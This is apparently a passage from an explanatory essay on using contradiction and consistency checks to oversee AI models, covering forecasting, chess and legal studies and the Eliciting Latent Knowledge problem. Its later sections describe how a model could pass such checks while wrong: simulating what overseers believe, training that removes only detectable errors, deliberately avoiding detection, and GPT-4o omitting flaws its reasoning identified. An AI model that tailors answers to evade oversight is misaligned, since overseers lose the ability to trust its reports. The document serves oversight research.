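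Still, this trade-off would be bad wherever contradictions are rare. On the captions, gpt-oss found 21.5 percentage points more of the contradictions but mislabelled 21.9 points more of the neutral pairs. If only a tenth of these new errors were false contradictions, the same rates applied to 10,000 pairs with 120 real contradictions would mean about 26 more contradictions found and more than 200 additional false alarms.

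Results were much better when the researchers used only premises that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had rated as highly helpful. On the captions, gpt-oss then got 68.4% of the contradictions and 94.8% of the neutral pairs right, keeping nearly all the gain on contradictions and losing almost no accuracy on neutral pairs. But Claude had seen the correct label when it rated the premises. An overseer doesn't have the labels, as Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures show only what good selection could achieve.

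The researchers rated 36% of gpt-oss's premises for the captions and 56% of Llama's as wrong. Some of those premises may have been true, because a true premise that didn't help with the pair would also have counted as wrong.

One case counted as a success shows how easily a further fact can reverse a verdict. The text is about Maurice Généreux, a Canadian doctor who in 1996 prescribed two men drugs that allowed them to commit suicide. According to the text, he was the first doctor in North America convicted of assisting a suicide, followed in 1999 by Jack Kevorkian. The claim is that Kevorkian's actions influenced Généreux. The model generated the premise that nobody can be influenced by actions that happen after their own, and labelled the pair a contradiction, which matches the official label. But Kevorkian had been helping patients to die since 1990, nine years before his conviction, so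 he could well have influenced Généreux. The premise about influence is true, but the contradiction also depends on the unstated and false premise that Kevorkian acted only after Généreux.

A premise can also hide a conflict. One text says that the "immediate family" members who may request a birth certificate are parents, guardians, grandparents and spouses. The claim is that immediate family includes siblings. Without a premise, the model answered "contradiction", the official label, because siblings weren't on the list. With the premise that siblings usually count as immediate family, though some policies leave them out, it answered "neutral". The phrase's usual meaning is irrelevant if the text defines it.

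### Explanations that reconcile two claims

Chan and colleagues, who had language models reconcile pairs such as the one about Cassie and her coffee, were deliberately looking for premises that remove conflicts. A one-sentence explanation E succeeded if Gemma-4-31B-it judged that it met two conditions:

- The first statement and E together make the second statement most likely true.
- E doesn't contradict the first statement.

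Success rates ranged from 11% to 63%, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. Most explanations met the second condition, but the first was harder for most models to meet. Reasoning for longer didn't seem to help. Among models that reasoned first, doubling the length of the output was associated with 44% lower odds of success, even after the researchers adjusted for the model and for how many annotators had called the pair a contradiction.

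Gemma accepted somewhat too many explanations. Two of the researchers judged 104 explanations themselves and agreed on 79. Among those 79, Gemma accepted nine that both researchers had rejected and rejected five that both had accepted, so it accepted 21 in total, compared with the researchers' 17. In a separate test, it accepted between 2% and 6% of explanations that sounded relevant but were designed to fail.

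These explanations are consistent with the rule that adding a premise can't remove a contradiction. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" conflict only if K contains a default such as "people buy coffee to drink it themselves". Explaining that she buys it for her coworkers gives a reason to drop that default. If K contained only truths without exceptions, no explanation could reconcile two conflicting claims without denying one of them or part of K.

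Neither of the two conditions requires the explanation to be true. If an overseer dismissed every flag for which the best model could write an acceptable explanation, more than 60% of the flags on these pairs would disappear without anyone checking the facts. The odds of success fell by only about 13% for every ten additional annotators, out of 100, who called a pair a contradiction. A model's ability to write an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the conflict isn't real.

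### When is it right to reconcile?

Suppose one web page says Mozart was born in Salzburg, another says Mozart was born in Vienna, and a checker flags the two as contradictory. The second page may be about the composer's son Franz Xaver, who was also a composer and was born in Vienna. If that page gives Mozart's birth year as 1791, it is about the son, and the flag was a false alarm. If it says that this Mozart wrote *The Magic Flute*, it is about the father, and the page contains an error. Deciding between these possibilities takes evidence beyond the two birthplace claims.

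An explanation should also fit all the other information available to the checker. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) notes that logicians who study abduction, the search for explanations, usually require this. In the paper's example, a database implies that Bob is a theorist because he publishes in mathematics. Adding the rule that no theorist is an AI expert rules out any explanation that makes Bob an AI expert. Chan and colleagues explicitly tested their explanations only against the first statement, so an explanation could pass while conflicting with a third source that the judge never saw.

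Some explanations implicitly change one of the claims. In one of Chan and colleagues' pairs, the first statement is that a single large clay pot cooked all of a group's food, and the second is that the group used multiple clay pots to cook. The best model's explanation was that the pot wore out and the group replaced it several times. Gemma accepted this, but if the group used several pots in turn, no single pot cooked all the food, so the explanation contradicts the first statement as most people would read it.

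How hard to look for an explanation of an apparent contradiction depends on the purpose of the check. Chan and colleagues mention that some American courts read the provisions of a law as compatible whenever they can, which makes sense because judges have to apply every provision. Someone who compares a model's answers to find errors can't assume that all the answers are right, so it is safer to keep the flag open and attach the explanation as a hypothesis, along with what would confirm it. Chan and colleagues also expect later steps to validate the explanations before anyone relies on them.

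Two sources may also contradict each other because people really disagree, in which case there is no error to fix. *RDF Surfaces* (2024), a proposal for using classical logic on the Web, counts such disagreement as a good reason for a contradiction and faulty data as a bad one. It argues that open contradictions are safer than hidden assumptions, which can lead to conflicts that nobody can discover.

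### Reporting the premises with each flag

Since one premise can create or remove a flag, a checker should report which premises each flag depends on. This is routine for solvers. Those in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* can return an "unsat core", a subset of the formulas that is inconsistent on its own. If a solver lacks this feature, a program can remove the formulas one at a time, putting each back only if the remaining ones are consistent without it. The result is a minimal inconsistent set, in which every formula is necessary for the contradiction.

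*Linked Open Data Validity* (2019) gives an example that combines DBpedia with ArCo, a database of Italian cultural heritage. A reasoner reports an inconsistency concerning the Colosseum. The relevant statements are:

1. ArCo's record 20734 is a cultural site.
2. Record 20734 is the same thing as DBpedia's Colosseum.
3. DBpedia's Colosseum is a legal actor.
4. "Legal actor" in DBpedia means the same as "agent role" in ArCo.
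5. Nothing is both a cultural site and an agent role.
6. DBpedia's Colosseum is a venue.

The first five statements are inconsistent together, and the sixth is left out because the conflict doesn't depend on it. The list shows that the error could be in the link between the two records (2) or the translation between categories (4), whereas a flag alone would suggest that one of the databases has a fact wrong about the Colosseum. The fourth statement looks doubtful because an actor and a role are different things, and if it is wrong, the two databases don't contradict each other about the Colosseum.

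A core lists only one way of deriving the conflict. If there is a second derivation, the contradiction will remain even when a premise in the first is false, so the solver has to run again after each correction. The formulas also have to match the original answers. Annotators checked 100 cases from *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* and found translation mistakes in eight. The program returned "unknown" for all eight.

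What gets flagged also depends on which premises a reviewer may question. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) treats the background knowledge as correct and looks for mistakes only in the new material. In its example, two new rules together imply that everyone is a researcher, while the background includes the statement that Pam isn't one. Trusting the background makes the search much faster, since the mistake must then be in the rules. But if Pam is a researcher, the reviewer will change a rule to fit a false statement. This approach therefore suits background knowledge from an approved anatomy textbook better than premises that a language model has just written.

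A useful report would also say where each premise came from and how it could fail. For Mozart's birthplaces, it might look like this:

| Premise | Source | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both pages are about the same Mozart | Matching surnames | One page is about his son |
| A person has one birthplace | Meaning of "born in" | Hardly at all |
| Salzburg and Vienna don't overlap | List of places | The list describes another place with the same name |

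A reviewer should start with the weakest premise, because the chance that all the premises are true can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one is. Here the weakest is the first premise, which is about identity. Ambiguous names also caused about half of AuContraire's false alarms, so checking identity first would have saved its reviewers a lot of time.

Listing the premises also lets reviewers deal with many flags at once. If a thousand flags depend on the same faulty link between two categories, correcting that link removes every flag that has no other basis. Paulheim and Gangemi grouped the conflicts their reasoner found in DBpedia, so an expert could trace errors in millions of statements with little work. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) similarly looks for the "culprit" behind each conflict between categories in Wikidata, which may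 be a statement several links away from the flagged entry.

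## What can an overseer catch when the model knows more?

A list of premises helps an overseer only if somebody knew to put the right ones on it, and a model may know many facts that its overseer doesn't. Suppose a model makes two claims about a star:

- "The star is of spectral type O and is still fusing hydrogen in its core."
- "The star is five billion years old."

Suppose a model says that a star is O-type and that it is a billion years old. Most people would see no conflict between these claims. An astronomer would know that at least one is false, because O-type stars are so massive that they use up the hydrogen in their cores within roughly ten million years.

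Let A be all the model's answers together, K the overseer's background set, and K′ a larger set of true premises that includes K. The overseer can't detect the contradiction if both of these lines hold:

K ∧ A ⊭ ⊥

K′ ∧ A ⊨ ⊥

Under the strict standard, adding premises never removes a contradiction. So any contradiction the overseer derives from true premises is a real error, however much more the model knows. But if the overseer finds no contradiction, this shows only that the answers are compatible with K.

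### Chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues tested how much an overseer can find with a very small K. They applied consistency rules to chess evaluation, forecasting, and legal judgment, where it is hard to tell whether a single answer is right.

The main chess experiment used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often its ratings differed when the rule required them to be the same, or nearly the same for the recommended move.

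| Change that shouldn't affect the rating | Positions | Differs by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

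In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. Even an amateur can see that the two ratings are inconsistent.

The high rates for rotation and reflection are partly due to the test's design. The researchers tried seven transformations of each board and recorded the largest difference. They also used random arrangements for these boards, whereas the other boards came from a database of games.

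Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm to look for boards on which Leela was especially inconsistent. Differences above 0.5 occurred on 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards the algorithm tried, compared with 0.05% of random boards. Differences above 0.05 were less common than on random boards, so the algorithm was better than random sampling at finding serious failures but not failures in general.

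For forecasting, the researchers wrote or collected 380 questions and tested two older OpenAI models. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
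| Running totals and sports records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row isn't comparable with the first because violations of the two rules are scored differently. A violation of the negation rule is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong. Fluri and colleagues inferred from GPT-4's small improvement on Bayes' rule that complex checks might keep finding errors as models get better. The two models' scores on this rule can be compared with each other, but they come from only 51 sets of questions.

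In one legal experiment, a classifier predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a fact shouldn't have changed its prediction. Across 500 cases, rewording a random fact reversed a prediction only when the predicted probability was already close to 50%. But rewording the fact that the classifier weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions. An overseer needs access to the model's internals to find that fact.

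In the other, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants. The researchers made ten altered versions of each criminal record, all clearly better or worse than the original. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The rule that a longer criminal record shouldn't help a defendant is a norm rather than a law of logic, but few people would dispute it.

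### What these rules can't reach

An overseer can apply the rules knowing only how chess pieces move, how probabilities add up, and that a sports record can't get worse, so the rules can expose errors even in an engine that no human can beat. But most of the rules compare an answer only with answers to nearly the same question, so they can miss an error that affects all of those answers in the same way. For example, an engine that overvalues knights by the same amount everywhere will give a position and its mirror image the same wrong rating, and a model that refuses bail to everyone will pass the bail check.

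An overseer can sometimes catch more by using the laws of probability, because the model's own answers may supply a premise that the overseer lacks. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that the star is of type O and still fusing hydrogen in its core, and a 95% probability that it is five billion years old. The probability of both must then be at least 90%, since each has a 5% chance of being false. If the overseer asks about the combination in a separate conversation, the model may use its knowledge of how long such stars last and answer 1%. The overseer has then found a contradiction without knowing any astronomy. This works only if the model applies its knowledge to the combined question but not to the separate ones.

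### Generating checks for forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated this kind of test. Their program works as follows:

1. Collect forecasting questions from prediction markets and news articles, or have a language model write them.
2. Have GPT-4o write related questions, such as the negation of a question or a combination of two.
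3. Where a check combines several questions, have a model rate how relevant they are to each other, and keep the best combinations. This removes questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%.
4. Have a model reject sets that lack the intended logical relation, for example because the "negation" isn't an exact negation.
5. Ask the forecaster each question separately.

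A language model therefore supplies most of K. If the model writes a faulty negation in step 2 and step 4 doesn't catch the mistake, a perfectly consistent forecaster can fail the check.

To measure inconsistency, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a trader could be sure of earning from the forecasts. If a forecaster gives both of two rival candidates a 60% chance, someone could sell a bet on each for 60 cents, with each bet paying a dollar if its candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. The actual measure uses a more elaborate market. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, it is:

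V = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

If p and q add up to 1, the expression in brackets is 1 and V is 0. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, V is about 0.01, which the researchers used as their threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but V is about 0.06, which makes sense because a few points matter more when one outcome is nearly certain.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, exceeded the threshold on 58% of the negation pairs from prediction markets. To test whether consistent forecasters were also more accurate, the researchers compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. The table gives the correlations, and a positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The third column shows which checks a forecaster would pass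 by always answering 50%.

| Check | Rule | Always 50% passes? | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same forecast | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
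| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q and "not Q", weighted by their probabilities | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
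| Two-step conditional | The same rule with three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the news questions, the three checks that the 50% forecaster fails have the highest correlations with accuracy. This suggests that an overseer should prefer checks that an uninformative answer can't pass. But the pattern is weaker on the market questions, and the study covered only a small range of forecasters.

All ten checks together had a correlation of 0.62 with accuracy on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. But the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link between consistency and accuracy may therefore exist because more capable models do better on both. These figures also compare whole forecasters, so they don't show which of a forecaster's answers are wrong.

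The researchers then adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider a question and its negation together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

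### Newer models

Later models do much better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it tested on two such checks. These test whether a model gives consistent probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes, and whether it rates an outcome at least as likely as any outcome that implies it.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a harder test. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette may be careful or careless. The models had to judge this from the newspaper's record of past reports. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be:

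0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's overall forecast with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, were significantly less consistent.

Because Potash had calculated the correct probabilities, he could also test whether inconsistency reveals errors. Within every model, answers that were further apart tended to be less accurate (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But even when GPT-6.1 Sol's answers agreed almost exactly, its forecasts were off by an average of 0.25 on the log-odds scale, or about six percentage points near 50%. On items with phrases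 such as "most sources are careful", some of this error depends on how the model turns words into numbers. The prompts contained all the evidence, so the test doesn't measure what an overseer would miss for lack of knowledge.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions, including negations, sets of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, and chains such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The forecaster still gave logically inconsistent answers, so the researchers compared several ways of correcting them afterwards.

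Two of the methods removed every violation. One adjusted the forecasts mathematically to make them consistent, which improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The other used a language model to reconcile the forecasts, which made the Brier score 4.0% worse. An overseer who received the language model's reconciled forecasts would find no violations of these rules, although the forecasts had become less accurate.

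Yuan and colleagues did better with a third method, training a small model to correct the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the evidence behind the forecasts. The training also rewarded accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known, and an overseer may not have such questions.

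### How a model could stay consistent and wrong

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how training could produce answers that are consistent with everything an overseer can check. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show if the system follows a given plan. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

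Two different reporters would have the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with its prediction of what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan. The two disagree only when a person would be wrong, for example when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, and the training contains no such cases. If people sometimes label cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

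The human simulator bases its answers on the video, the plan and K, so they are likely to be consistent with K even when the predictor has information that contradicts them.

Christiano and colleagues consider whether comparing answers across many cases could expose the human simulator. In their example, the vault stops a thief 1% of the time and something interferes with the camera another 1% of the time, and the diamond looks safe in both situations. Some plans have a feature, X, that people can see and consider harmless, but it raises the chance of interference to 49%, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the cases with X.

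The human simulator attributes about half of these apparent successes to interference and half to the vault stopping a thief. It therefore reports each in about 25% of cases but hardly ever reports both, whereas two independent events with those chances would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports interference in 49% of cases and a stopped thief in 1%, and its answers don't show this pattern. An overseer could therefore notice something odd in the simulator's answers without knowing what X does.

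However, a reporter trained to pass such comparisons might learn to look consistent instead of learning to translate. Christiano and colleagues suspect this is always possible, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also argue that it could be easier than honest translation, but they call that argument "very far from watertight". They reject a training strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, and they don't estimate how likely such cases are. Their argument is a good reason not to treat consistency as proof of honesty, but it isn't evidence that current models behave like human simulators.

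### Selection and deliberate avoidance

Training can produce such answers without any intent on the model's part. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error, of which the overseer can detect 60, and developers use the overseer's flags to train away 90% of those. The model still makes 46 kinds of error, only six of them detectable, so its total has fallen by just 54% while its detectable errors have fallen by 90%. This doesn't require the model to have any information about the overseer, because the training only corrects errors that the overseer flags.

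To deliberately avoid detection, the model would have to represent what the overseer can check and choose its answers accordingly. Christiano and colleagues discuss a related possibility, a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, but they offer no experimental evidence of it.

The evidence for selection is indirect. The adjusted forecasts of GPT-4o-mini and the reconciled forecasts of GPT-5.1 show that removing inconsistencies doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When von Rad and colleagues trained models to agree across languages, shared errors increased, although correct agreement increased more. A much more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would train a model on the flags of an overseer who lacks particular facts and then count the errors that depend on those facts.

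The evidence for deliberate avoidance is weaker still. In tests by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers sometimes left out flaws that its reasoning had identified, but no evidence links these omissions to what an overseer could check. GPT-5.4's coherent but wrong answers about legal deadlines don't show avoidance either, since the model may only have made them consistent with each other.

An overseer could ask the same factual question several times, changing who it says will check the answer. If the model gives a different age for a star when it is told an astronomer will check, its answer depends on the reader's knowledge. This wouldn't prove intent, because a human simulator might also answer differently for a reader who knows more.

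### Can the overseer close the gap?

An overseer can get missing background facts from experts or independent models. An astronomer needs only one fact to find the contradiction about the star, but an overseer who thinks the two claims are unrelated has no reason to ask about the lifetimes of O-type stars. So it is better to show the expert all the model's answers than to ask for particular facts. A second model can check the answers more cheaply, but it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the first.

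This approach doesn't help with facts that no expert knows. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach people whatever the model has learned, but doubt that this would always be affordable. For example, a future model might predict how proteins fold, but training one that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might cost far more. People would then have accurate predictions but not the premises behind them.

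An overseer can also keep the checks secret until the model has answered. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing randomly chosen cases, so that a reporter can't predict which of its answers have to agree. Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 possible checks, and a false account would fail ten of them. A random selection of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. Secrecy helps the overseer make better use of existing premises, but it doesn't add any, so an account that is consistent with everything in K still passes all 1,000 checks.

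It may also be hard for a model to keep a false account consistent. Fluri and colleagues mention the assumption that consistent answers are easier to give when telling the truth. Suppose K connects a false answer to 20 other questions, and the model has a 90% chance of adjusting each answer correctly, independently of the others. It gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time. With two connected questions, it succeeds 81% of the time. If K doesn't connect the false answer to any other question, the model has nothing to adjust, so the false account is no harder to keep consistent than the truth.

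The calculation assumes that the model adjusts its answers one at a time. A human simulator would instead work out a single set of beliefs that a person would hold and base all its answers on that, so they would agree without separate adjustments. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the 2021 paper, argues that picking a possible world that fits the observations can sometimes take a reporter less computation than translating honestly. But the predictor has already done much of the computation that a direct translator needs, so Christiano and colleagues think that some consistency check might make honesty take much less computation. They haven't found one that is sure to do so.

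An overseer can still make false accounts harder to maintain by asking questions whose answers are linked by trusted premises. For the star, the overseer could ask about its mass, its brightness and the ages of other stars in the same cluster. Astronomy textbooks explain how these quantities relate to the star's age, so a false age would have to fit several other answers. Such questions are much harder to find for an event that left few traces, such as a private conversation between two people.
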